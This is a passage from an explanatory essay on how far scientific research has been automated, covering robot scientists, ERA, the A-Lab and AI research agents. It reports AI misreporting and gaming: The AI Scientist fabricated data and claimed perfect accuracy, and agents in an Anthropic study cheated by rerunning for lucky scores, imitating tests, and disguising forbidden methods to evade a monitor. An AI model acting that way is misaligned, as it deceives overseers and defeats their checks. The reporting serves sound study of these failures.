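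There has been no clear reversal since. The 2026 review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites newer comparisons in which foundation models do better on some measures, but it treats the question as open. In another 2026 paper, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, a method without neural networks was competitive with deep-learning models on a related task.

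The problem may be the kind of data more than the amount. Two of the screens that GEARS learned from measured over 170,000 cells each but covered only 1,543 and 1,092 altered genes, and measuring another cell with the same gene altered is mostly a repeat. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that prior training on millions of ordinary cells, which don't show what altering a gene does, helped very little. Prior training on cells with altered genes made a simple linear model better than everything else they tested.

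### A machine that writes the prediction software

In all these cases, people designed the learning program. Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a Google system, automates that work as well. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop much like FunSearch's in mathematics, in which a language model keeps rewriting programs to raise a score. In ERA, a person supplies the data and a description of the task as well as the score. The ERA paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026, and *The AI scientist arrives* (Ying, 2026) treats it as one of three papers that mark a turning point for autonomous research.

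Before each rewrite, the system must decide whether to keep polishing its best program or go back to one it has neglected. It picks the program with the highest value of:

rank + c × (1 ÷ n) × √N ÷ (1 + V)

Better programs have a higher rank. V is the number of times the search has visited a program or built on its descendants, N is the total of these counts, n is the number of programs, and c sets how much the search explores. The system can therefore return to a mediocre program that it has rarely visited. Scores usually level off after 300 to 1,000 programs.

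Users can also give ERA ideas from published papers, which greatly improved its results. One test was to combine data from single cells measured in different laboratories, removing the differences between laboratories but keeping the biological ones. The researchers gave ERA summaries of existing methods, had it combine them in pairs, and added proposals from other AI systems. Of the 87 resulting programs, 40 beat every method on the public leaderboard, and the best scored 14% higher than the top published method. Much of its advantage came from running one known method on the output of another, an idea that appeared on attempt 429.

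ERA chose its programs on one dataset and the researchers tested them on others, so it hadn't simply memorised the leaderboard. The evidence on COVID-19 is a little weaker. ERA's forecasts of American hospital admissions had an average error score of 26 over the 2024–25 season, compared with 29 for the official forecast, which combines the work of dozens of expert teams. But the teams made their forecasts during the season, while ERA made its forecasts retrospectively. The 14 ERA methods that beat the official forecast did so over only three weeks of forecast dates, and with so many candidates, some could have beaten it by chance.

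Aygün and colleagues also report expert-level results in labelling satellite images, predicting the activity of over 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish, calculating difficult integrals and forecasting time series. They say ERA cuts the time needed to explore a set of ideas from weeks or months to hours or days. They distinguish this from scientific discovery, which requires reasoning about theories and causes. ERA can find that two methods work better together, but it judges them by a measure that a person has already chosen.

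### Data, scores and people

RNA gives the clearest evidence that data matter. Deep learning predicts RNA structures badly, and the lack of an agreed score can't explain this, because RNA is in the same contest as proteins and assessors can use the same score. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is that there are far fewer measured RNA structures to learn from, although RNA may also be inherently harder to predict. Materials had the opposite problem. GNoME had plenty of data and could generate more, but it could score only one thing, and it improved rapidly at that.

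A large dataset and a clear score are not enough. Protein researchers had a blind test, a good score and a growing archive of structures throughout the years when progress stopped. They were missing a method, as chess and Go programmers had been. Large datasets and clear scores may also be partly a sign of an easy problem, since they tend to exist where measurements are cheap and the question is well defined. A field that builds a large dataset may therefore still not get a system as successful as AlphaFold.

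We can't learn much from these cases about how long AI takes to cross the range of human ability, because most of these tasks had no human range to cross. Nobody can look at a list of several hundred amino acids and see the folded shape, and Lupas and colleagues wonder whether the problem was too hard for the human mind. The closest thing to a human competitor was an expert with a computer. For much of CASP's history, teams with human input did better than fully automatic servers, but in 2024 the best single entry for individual proteins came from a server.

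ERA is different because people also write scientific software, some of them very well. On the single-cell task, it surpassed the best published human work in one project. But most of its winning programs were built from methods that people had already invented, which gave it a considerable head start.

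## How far have laboratory experiments been automated?

AlphaFold and the learned weather models were trained on measurements that people had already made. When the measurements don't exist yet, a person or a machine has to run an experiment. Ross King's robot Adam did this as part of a full research cycle in 2009, and his group published enough detail to show which steps the robot did and which people did.

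### One cycle of Adam

Adam looked for the genes that code for "orphan" enzymes in baker's yeast. An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. It is an orphan if biologists think the reaction happens in yeast but don't know which gene codes for the enzyme.

The robot started from a model of yeast metabolism, the network of reactions that turns food into what the cell needs. In *The Automation of Science*, King, Rowland and colleagues (2009) report that the model covered about 1,200 genes and 800 chemicals. Its builders wrote it as logical statements so that a program could trace a path from the food to the finished products and work out whether losing a reaction would harm the cell. *Using a logical model to predict the growth of yeast* says the model included most of what people knew about yeast metabolism.

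The paper's *Supporting Online Material* sets out what Adam did with it:

1. Find a reaction in the model that has no known gene and whose loss should interfere with growth.
2. Look up genes that make the same kind of enzyme in other species.
3. Search yeast's DNA for similar genes. Each match becomes a hypothesis: this gene makes that enzyme.
4. From the chemicals in stock, pick those within two reactions of the enzyme in the network.
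5. Grow ordinary yeast and a strain that lacks the suspected gene, each with and without one of these chemicals.
6. Compare the growth curves.

If the gene does make the enzyme, the chemical should affect the two strains differently. Roughly, Adam was checking whether this quantity differs from zero:

(M₊ − M₀) − (W₊ − W₀)

M is the growth of the strain that lacks the gene, W is the growth of ordinary yeast, and the plus sign means the chemical is present. The second bracket matters because a chemical such as lysine might help any yeast grow.

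Step 4 is a simple rule. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* describes King's method of choosing the cheapest series of experiments, which was used on an earlier, smaller problem about one well-understood pathway.

One of the enzymes helps yeast to make lysine, and biologists had studied it since the 1950s without settling which genes were responsible. Adam's database held only one gene for it, from a rat. The search found three similar genes in yeast, and each gave a hypothesis. Three suitable chemicals were in stock. The robot took the strains from its freezer, grew them in wells and measured how cloudy each well became. The results fitted all three hypotheses.

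### What people checked by hand

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Twelve hypotheses with no earlier evidence passed the usual statistical test, meaning that chance alone would produce such a result less than 5% of the time.

People then checked Adam's conclusions in two ways. For the lysine enzyme, they purified the proteins that the three genes make and measured their activity directly, which confirmed all three. They also searched the literature on all 20 genes and found that six of the answers were already known. Adam had treated those enzymes as orphans because its database was incomplete. The six known answers gave the group an independent check, and Adam had picked the right gene in each case.

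The same search turned up a probable mistake. Adam concluded that a gene called BCY1 makes an enzyme that breaks down glutamine. This was among its statistically strongest results, and all 11 chemicals it tried had the predicted effect. But BCY1 was already known to help control other enzymes, which may be enough to explain the odd growth. More repeats wouldn't have exposed the error, because the measurements were fine and Adam's model, which contained no control mechanisms, couldn't represent this explanation.

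Before the experiments began, Stephen Oliver and Pınar Pir of the University of Cambridge had also helped to build the model and designed the experiments' basic format, such as the growth conditions, according to the university. *The Automation of Science* calls the knowledge Adam produced "modest" but not trivial, which seems fair. It also calls the hardware and software "brittle". Adam could run alone for a few days, but it was wise to keep a technician nearby.

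### Eve and the search for drugs

Eve, King's drug-discovery robot, had its hardware in place by early 2009. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes three stages of Eve's work. Eve first tests a random part of its compound collection. It then retests the compounds that seemed to work, because a single quick test gives many false positives. Finally, it fits a formula that predicts a compound's activity from its chemical structure, and uses the formula to choose the next 64 compounds. It favours compounds with high predicted activity and those whose activity is very uncertain, since testing the uncertain ones improves the formula.

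The tests were also new. To look for malaria drugs, the group replaced one of yeast's own genes with the malaria parasite's version in some strains and with the human version in another. A promising compound slows the strains with the parasite gene but not the strain with the human gene. Developing each test took about one person-month and $15,000, much cheaper than usual, and Eve could then screen over 10,000 compounds a day.

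Eve's best-known early result was that TNP-470, a compound that researchers had investigated as a cancer drug, strongly blocks an enzyme in one malaria parasite. The parasite's enzyme was 1,000 times more sensitive to it than the human one. But this result came from Eve's first two stages, which are ordinary screening and retesting. The evidence that the third stage saves money came from an economic model. Eve also had no equipment for making new compounds, so it could only choose among those it already had. In a similar later finding, Eve helped to identify which enzyme is the target of triclosan, a toothpaste ingredient that people already suspected of working against malaria (Walter, 2020, *The Robot Scientists Are Coming. But That's Not a Bad Thing*).

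### The Chalmers system

Eve has since moved to Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, where King's group has connected it to language models and automated reasoning. The university announced the results in September 2026 in Wik's *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (2026). The journal paper, *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026), is more measured than that headline.

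The system starts with about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast, such as which strains tolerate which chemicals. A program searches these for patterns that can be written as logical rules, and it found 735. A statistical model then links the rules to existing measurements of the amino acids inside thousands of yeast strains. For example, one rule picks out strains with poor resistance to lithium, and according to the model, these strains tend to contain less arginine. That suggests testing whether added arginine helps yeast tolerate lithium. The procedure produced 1,933 such hypotheses.

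The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, is used only after this. It drafts several plans for testing a hypothesis, a second agent picks the best, and a third turns it into instructions for the robots. The robots grow the yeast for 20 hours, and a mass spectrometer measures the chemicals inside the cells.

The group ran new experiments on seven of the 1,933 hypotheses, or about 0.4%, and checked one more against data it already had. The system proposed another hypothesis from its own results, and the robots tested that too.

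| Added to the yeast | Stress | Predicted effect on resistance | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | Caffeine | Weaker | Weaker |
| Glutamate | Spermine | Weaker | Weaker |
| Aminoadipate (the system's follow-up) | Formic acid | Stronger | Stronger |
| Glutamate | Formic acid | Weaker | Stronger |
| Glutamine | Acetic acid | Stronger | Weaker |
| Lysine | Very concentrated sugar | Weaker | Stronger |
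| Arginine | Lithium | Stronger | No clear effect |
| Proline | Lactic acid | Stronger | No clear effect |
| Proline (existing data) | Formic acid | Weaker | No clear effect |

Three predictions were right, three were the opposite of what happened, and the other three tests showed no clear effect. Guessing the direction of the six clear effects would have done as well on average, though six is far too few to judge the method. Some of the wrong predictions still led to informative results. For instance, lysine had a strong effect on protection against concentrated sugar, and nobody had firmly linked the two before.

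The aminoadipate result is the best example of the loop working. Glutamate and formic acid had interacted unexpectedly, so the system looked for chemicals inside the cells that were associated with better growth in formic acid. It chose aminoadipate, the highest-ranked one that the laboratory had in stock, and predicted that adding it would improve growth. Growth improved by about 7% for each unit of concentration. However, aminoadipate and formic acid are each very toxic to yeast, and Brunnsåker and colleagues warn that this could distort the measurement.

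People prepared the stock solutions and the reference samples for the mass spectrometer, occasionally carried plates between machines, and moved scripts and data between computers that weren't on a network. They also reviewed each plan for safety before the robots ran it. The paper says the system needs no intellectual input from people beyond defining its scope and limits. But that scope included the form a hypothesis could take, and King says in the university's announcement that people remain essential for setting research priorities.

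### Seventeen years after Adam

King argues that skill in science is a continuum. If so, we might expect a robot scientist of 2026 to be much more skilled than Adam, and in some ways it is. The new system can propose far more hypotheses, measure the chemistry inside the cells as well as their growth, and write a workable plan for an experiment without a programmer specifying every step. Adam only recorded growth, so it could not have produced the aminoadipate follow-up.

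A rise from competence to expertise is harder to see. Both systems combine a database of facts about yeast with a fixed procedure for generating hypotheses, and both papers describe the resulting hypotheses as simple. When the Chalmers group tried more complicated hypotheses that combined several conditions, the language models sometimes confused the direction of an effect. The need for human help with physical tasks hasn't obviously fallen either, since Adam needed a technician only to load supplies, remove waste and deal with breakdowns.

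Adam's success rate was much higher, but the two rates aren't comparable. A gene that closely resembles a known gene often does the same job, so Adam's guesses were good before it ran any experiments. Predicting how yeast will respond to an untried pair of chemicals is harder. Neither group gave the same task to trained beginners or leading yeast biologists, so we don't know where either machine falls in the range of human ability, or whether Adam falls within it.

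The comparison is also a poor test of how fast such systems could improve. One university group built both, and the language model in the second was almost two years old when the paper appeared. More importantly, neither system got feedback on the scale of the millions of games that made AlphaZero strong. The Chalmers system ran eight new experiments and used the results of one to choose another. So 17 years without a clear rise to expertise doesn't refute the idea that skill follows quickly from plentiful feedback.

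The task Adam began isn't finished, either. King's group was still using robots to study yeast genes of unknown function in 2026 (Bjurström, Gower and colleagues, *Investigating uncharacterised genes in Saccharomyces cerevisiae using robot scientists*).

### The A-Lab's disputed compounds

The A-Lab tries to make solid materials from powders. Its targets are compounds that calculations predict to be stable, some of which also appear in Google DeepMind's database. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the process. A program trained on published recipes suggests up to five recipes for the target, based on those for similar compounds. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them in a furnace, grind the product and scan it with X-rays. Software then compares the pattern of scattered X-rays with the pattern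 the target should produce. If less than half of the product is the target, another program works out which reactions went wrong and proposes a different recipe.

The first version of the paper, titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, claimed that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Other scientists objected that the X-ray patterns didn't always identify the compounds unambiguously, and that the compounds might not be new.

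One difficulty is that the calculations, like GNoME's, assume perfectly ordered crystals, but in a real crystal two metals may share the same positions at random. The A-Lab counted a partly disordered version of its target as a success, though chemists might already know that version even if nobody had reported the perfectly ordered one.

The A-Lab's *Author Correction* concedes part of this. It explains that "novel" meant new to the A-Lab's prediction software and "not necessarily new to science". The A-Lab's makers removed one compound that had been included in the training data by mistake, then reanalysed the patterns of the other 40 by hand. They confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive, and reviewers checked this work. The corrected claim is 36 of 57 targets, and the title no longer includes "novel".

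The machine made 36 of the 57 compounds it was asked to make, which is a real achievement in handling powders. Thirty of the 36 came from recipes modelled on published ones, and the learning loop added the other six. This result doesn't show that the machine is an expert chemist, since only 30% of its 353 recipes worked and many of the samples contained a lot of unwanted material. The evidence also no longer supports the claim that it discovered dozens of new materials.

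Eleven of the 17 targets the A-Lab clearly failed to make involved slow reactions. A chemist would normally grind the sample again and heat it for longer or at a higher temperature, but its software couldn't choose to do this. When people did it by hand, they made two more of the targets.

### What slows the cycle down

The obvious limit is waiting. For a learner that needs 1,000 rounds one after another, the main step alone would take:

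| What happens in each round | Time per round | Time for 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A computer checks a short proof or runs a short program | About a second | 17 minutes |
| The A-Lab heats a powder | 4 hours | 5½ months |
| The Chalmers system grows yeast | 20 hours | 2 years and 3 months |
| Adam grows yeast | Up to 5 days | Up to 14 years |

Most of these times would be longer in practice, because the powder has to cool and the mass spectrometer has to process the yeast. Faster robots would barely help, since they can't speed up the yeast's growth. Some physical experiments are much quicker. A towing tank at MIT, which drags objects through water to study vibrations, ran 100,000 experiments with little supervision. Walter notes, however, that it had to pause after each one to let the water settle.

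More equipment lets a lab run more experiments at once. Adam could start over a thousand experiments a day, even though each took days to finish. The Chalmers group tested each hypothesis on its own plate. Growing the plates for all 1,933 hypotheses one at a time would take about four and a half years, while growing a hundred at once would take only a few weeks. Running plates in parallel would be a good way to search a long list of hypotheses, but each round would take as long as before.

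Someone has to write the scoring program for a search like FunSearch, just as someone had to spend a month and $15,000 setting up each of Eve's tests. After that, running the program again costs almost nothing, whereas running a test again uses up compounds, plates and machine time. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast between mathematics, where checking a candidate costs next to nothing, and biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

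Laboratory measurements are noisy, so they have to be repeated, whereas a proof checker gives the same answer every time and needs only one run. Two wells with the same yeast and the same food won't grow identically, so Adam used 24 wells for each combination of strain and medium. If the errors are independent, averaging n wells reduces the error by a factor of √n, so the average of 24 wells is about five times as precise as a single well. Doubling that precision would take 96 wells. In the Chalmers study, 336 of the 976 samples that went through the mass spectrometer were reference samples, used only to keep the instrument's readings comparable.

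Even a precise result may not show whether the explanation behind a prediction is right. The Chalmers hypotheses held that adding a substance raises its level inside the cell and that the higher level changes resistance. When the robots added glutamate to yeast under stress from spermine, resistance fell as predicted, but the level of glutamate inside the cells hadn't risen, perhaps because the cells had turned it into something else. The explanation was therefore probably wrong. The group knew this only because it had also measured the inside of the cells, and a system that learned from growth alone would have counted the experiment as a success.

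Handling materials is another limit. Yeast in liquid is easy for robots to handle, because a machine can move measured drops between wells thousands of times. Powders are harder because they differ in density, hardness and how they flow, and the A-Lab could only use ones that are stable in air. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) lists solids, maintenance and the move to larger quantities among the recurring obstacles for automated laboratories, and notes that each system depends on purpose-built apparatus. Much other laboratory equipment is designed for a person to carry plates across the room or copy files. Brunnsåker and colleagues think a better layout or more specialised robots could remove the need to carry plates, which is probably the easiest of these limits to fix.

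Good records can sometimes remove the wait for a new experiment. The Chalmers system stores every result, including failures, in a form that software can search. When it proposed that proline weakens yeast's resistance to formic acid, it found an earlier experiment that had used proline as a control in formic acid. The data showed no such weakening, so the group could give the idea a low priority without growing more yeast.

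## Can a system that does the parts of research well carry out a whole project?

Two obstacles to automating a research project are slow experiments and errors that compound over the project's many steps. Compounding errors are easiest to study in machine learning, because its experiments run on computers and avoid delays such as waiting for yeast to grow.

### Twenty steps in a row

If a project has n steps, each with an independent probability p of success, and a single failure ruins it, the whole project succeeds with probability pⁿ.

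| Success rate per step | 20-step project | 100-step project |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | Almost never |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

A system that gets 95% of single steps right would fail more often than not on a 20-step project. Raising its accuracy on single steps by just four points, to 99%, would more than double its success rate on such projects.

Suppose a system fails at 20% of steps this year and halves that rate every year. Its success rate on 20-step projects would rise from 1% this year to 12%, 36% and 60% over the next three. Anyone who looked only at finished projects would see almost no successes and then a sudden rise, even though the steps had improved steadily.

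Real projects differ from this model in two ways. First, errors can often be fixed. If each step fails 5% of the time, but a check catches four out of five failures and the system tries again, the success rate per step rises to about 99%. Second, some steps are much harder than others. If one of the twenty steps succeeds only 10% of the time, the project can't succeed more often than that, however reliable the other nineteen become. We should therefore expect a sudden rise in the project's success rate if failures are occasional slips spread over many steps, but not if they come from one step that the machine can't do.

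### From questions to projects

Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, tested language models on both individual research tasks and whole projects. Experts in biology, chemistry, materials and physics broke research projects into recurring tasks, such as predicting what a reaction will produce, and collected 1,125 questions about those tasks. The models also attempted eight whole projects. In each one, the model proposed candidates such as molecules, a computer program evaluated them, and the model used the results to propose better ones.

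The best models of the time answered 60% to 75% of the questions correctly, depending on the field. Good scores on the questions usually went with good results on the related project, with striking exceptions in both directions.

GPT-5 scored 85% on questions about retrosynthesis, which means working backwards from a molecule to the ingredients a chemist could make it from. But when models had to plan a complete route, none beat older specialised software. They often wrote invalid descriptions of molecules, although they could write valid ones in other tasks. The individual steps seem to have become less reliable inside a longer task, making the overall success rate lower than multiplying the steps' separate success rates would suggest.

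The opposite happened with compounds built around a metal atom. No model answered questions about their properties well, yet three models found which of 1.37 million such compounds scored best on one electrical property within 100 suggestions. After each round the models could see which suggestions had scored well, and this feedback evidently made up for their weak knowledge.

Song and colleagues conclude that a model's scores on questions only partly predict how well it will do on a project. Much better models have come out since, so the scores themselves are out of date. The projects were also fairly narrow, because people had already chosen the goal and how to measure it.

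### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, built by the Japanese company Sakana AI with university researchers, attempts much more of a project. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe how it works. A person names a research area, and the system then goes through four stages:

1. A language model proposes ideas, each with a reason for pursuing it and a plan for the experiments. It searches the literature and drops ideas that are too close to existing work.
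2. The system writes code and runs the experiments. It tries several versions in parallel, repairs some of those that crash, and builds on the most promising. It first gets a simple version working, then tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and finally removes parts of the method to see which ones matter.
3. It writes a paper from its notes and charts, and looks for earlier work to cite.
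4. An automated reviewer writes five reviews and combines them into a decision.

The team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops are smaller and have lower standards than the main conference, and this one was about ideas that hadn't worked. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from AI, but not which ones. They gave one of the three an average score of 6.33, high enough that the organisers said they would probably have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it, as planned. The other two scored too low to be accepted.

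This was a first, but a modest one. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. People also picked the most promising results at each stage. Lu and colleagues say this only saved money, since the system would have produced the same three papers anyway, along with others. But the one-in-three success rate is for papers people had selected, and the rate for everything the system writes is probably lower.

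Carl, a system from the Autoscience Institute, had a better record. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reports that reviewers accepted three of its four papers without knowing an AI system had written them. But people had contributed to the papers to varying degrees, so the acceptances don't show what Carl can do alone.

Peer review can also miss serious faults. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues gave a later version of The AI Scientist data with deliberate errors that made a perfect score impossible. The system sometimes reported 100% accuracy anyway. It had apparently made up data for some of its analyses while stating that it used the original set. A reviewer who saw only the finished paper would have had little chance of noticing.

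Lu and colleagues argue that expertise can follow competence quickly. In machine learning, they say, a method that has only just begun to work can exceed human performance a few years later, given more computing power and data and better techniques. Their evidence is that The AI Scientist's papers scored higher with each newer generation of language models.

Those scores came from the automated reviewer, which is lenient. It accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected. Human reviewers in an earlier experiment at another conference made that mistake only 17% of the time, though they rejected many more good papers. The rising scores probably reflect some real improvement, but they don't show that the system is approaching the level of a good researcher.

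More recent work hasn't clearly moved beyond workshop level. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (October 2026), an AI agent chose its own questions and wrote five complete papers. AI reviewers rated the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and nobody compared their ratings with human reviewers' ratings.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

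In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to judge AI agents' research better than peer review does. They point out that when two committees at the NeurIPS conference reviewed the same papers, one would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only those that are accepted.

The test used the central questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data receives data unlike what it was built for. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for the language model, and a separate budget for computing.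 The original authors then graded the results from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed problems with rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People stepped in only to work around a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven colleagues whom the team had asked for predictions had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

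The authors nevertheless scored the papers 2 and 1. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own early approaches, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the study of personas, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours and spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors who had worked on that question, called this conclusion a "huge leap".

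The agents could also send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never accepted one and raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, but never started again with a different approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent. Both papers also broke the conference's page limit, which would have been enough to get them rejected unread.

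The agents lacked the judgement to see that their evidence was too weak and that it was time to try something else. These failures don't seem to be occasional slips. On five occasions a helper program misreported a result, and the main agent caught the error every time. More reliable engineering would therefore have done little for either paper. The team disagreed about whether to call the lack of judgement a lack of creativity, poor reasoning or an inability to let go of a first idea.

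The AI reviewer correctly identified both papers as bad, but this doesn't show that it could be used to train that judgement. A reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate, and training needs a reviewer that can also identify good work.

Two projects are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the team acknowledge that they had publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The original authors had worked on their papers for months, and nobody gave a new doctoral student the same six days the agents had, so we can't say whether the agents were below the human range or inside it.

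However, the result probably doesn't depend on one model or set of tools. The team repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software. This agent did find a real dataset to test its ideas on, but otherwise failed in much the same ways. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, most of it before settling on an approach.

### When the target is a number

In the same month, researchers at Anthropic reported a much more successful test of the same model in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). They had agents look for ways to train ten kinds of unwanted behaviour out of language models. These included deception, revealing private information and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

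Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent proposed a training method and wrote a program to carry it out, and a separate AI monitor checked the program for rule-breaking. The program then trained a small language model for about half an hour, and the agent received a score. The agents could see each other's results, build on the best ones, and continue for up to 48 hours.

The score combined three to five tests. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

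share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% on a test has closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers then took the geometric mean of the shares, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one test and none of it on another would score zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on only one test.

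The best-scoring methods reduced all ten kinds of behaviour, including on an extra test that the agents never saw, and the improvements carried over to larger models. But in two runs on sycophancy with the full system, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

| | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the main test | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Task | Answer an open question | Raise a score |
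| Feedback | Written reviews of drafts | A number after each short training run |
| What counted as success | The original authors' judgement | Tests that people had chosen in advance |
| Result | Two rejections | Improvement on all ten problems |

An agent with a measurable target doesn't have to make the decisions that Kirgis and colleagues' agents got wrong. It doesn't have to judge whether its evidence is convincing, because the tests are fixed, or work out that an approach has failed, because a better one ranks above it. It can try many bad ideas as long as it finds a few good ones. People had already done the harder part by deciding which behaviour mattered and how to measure it.

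Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, for ideas on seven of the ten problems and gave them up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took a little over six hours on average to get ahead.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. Each person submitted an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents' best result came from about 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The comparison mainly shows what many cheap attempts can achieve with a verifier. An agent cost about $4 an hour, whereas the researchers were paid $150. Still, starting agents from one of the human ideas didn't improve their results, which suggests that they needed little human direction on this kind of task.

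Agents can also cheat to raise their scores. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it built training data to imitate a test or disguised a forbidden method to evade the monitor. None of the methods reported as successes came from these attempts, but the researchers say that an agent that tried harder to get a high score could be harder to catch.

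Many research questions have no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of making AI safe are vague and hard to check, so a team of agents could produce a convincing answer with a serious error that neither they nor their supervisors notice. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to this kind of research. The two rejected papers were a safer case because experts who knew the question well were there to spot the mistakes.

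### What the laboratories report

Outsiders mostly can't check AI companies' own figures for how much research their systems do. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company reached its goal of an "automated research intern" in September. It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, set for March 2028, is an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and would need less supervision.

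OpenAI's research staff now use 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, counting a day as eight hours. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many people the agents could replace. An agent that spends a day on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem. High-level planning is a tiny share of what the agents write, and people still decide which ideas and results to pursue.

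In *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), Anthropic reports faster progress on work that is easy to check. In one test, an AI system gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. The success rate was about 20% in 2024, and fifteen months later the test had become too easy to be useful. If 20% is anywhere near what a beginner could do, AI went from beginner to expert level on this test much faster than it did in chess. But in this test somebody else has already chosen the question, designed the study and found the answer.

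In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. If the figure is accurate, agents have quickly taken on a larger role. But humans supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, so the figure is weak evidence that Claude could run a quarter of the company's projects alone.

It is also unclear how quickly agents are improving at the tasks researchers give them. OpenAI, which used an AI system to classify the results, says success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But the writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

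In OpenAI's data, which cover six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Some of those interventions may have been unnecessary, or a researcher may have had a new idea. But if half of such tasks would have failed without help, an agent working alone would complete five in a row, which is less than a week of human work, only about 3% of the time.

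## Why is generating hypotheses hard to automate?

Research agents do well when they are given a metric to improve, but badly when they have to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. Decades before these agents existed, philosophers and computer scientists were arguing about whether any procedure could produce good ideas.

### Popper against Simon and Langley

In 1840 the English philosopher William Whewell wrote that discovery begins with a "happy thought", and that no rules can guarantee one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, 20th-century philosophers built on this idea by separating the "context of discovery", in which somebody thinks of a hypothesis, from the "context of justification", in which people test it. Many of them regarded thinking of a hypothesis as an irrational leap that psychologists could study, and limited philosophy to the study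 of justification.

Karl Popper became the best-known defender of this view. He wrote his doctoral dissertation on the psychology of thinking, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the work convinced him that studying logic should come before studying how people think. His most famous book, published in German in 1935 and later in English as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, is about testing, despite its English title. Mabsout's *Abduction and economics* treats it as the classic denial that any method can generate new hypotheses. Popper thought a scientist could get a hypothesis from a dream, as long as the hypothesis made predictions that might turn out to be false.

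Herbert Simon was one of the first to argue, against Popper, that discovery can be rational (Downes, *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery*). He wrote programs with Pat Langley and others to prove it. Simon, Langley and Bradshaw argued in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving* (1981) that discovery takes the same steps as solving any other problem. The solver searches through possible answers, using rules of thumb, or heuristics, to avoid trying them all. The solver can generate candidates and test each, modify the best so far, or compare a candidate with the goal and make a change that reduces the difference.

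Simon and colleagues called methods like trial and error "weak methods", because they work in any subject but use little knowledge of it. Experts in a well-understood field have stronger methods and hardly need to search. Nobody has strong methods for a field that doesn't exist yet, so even a great scientist has to rely on trial and error there. Simon and colleagues found it ironic that revolutionary science looks more like the work of a novice than of an expert. If they are right, there may be little expertise for a machine to acquire in an entirely new field, but machines can do far more trial and error than people can.

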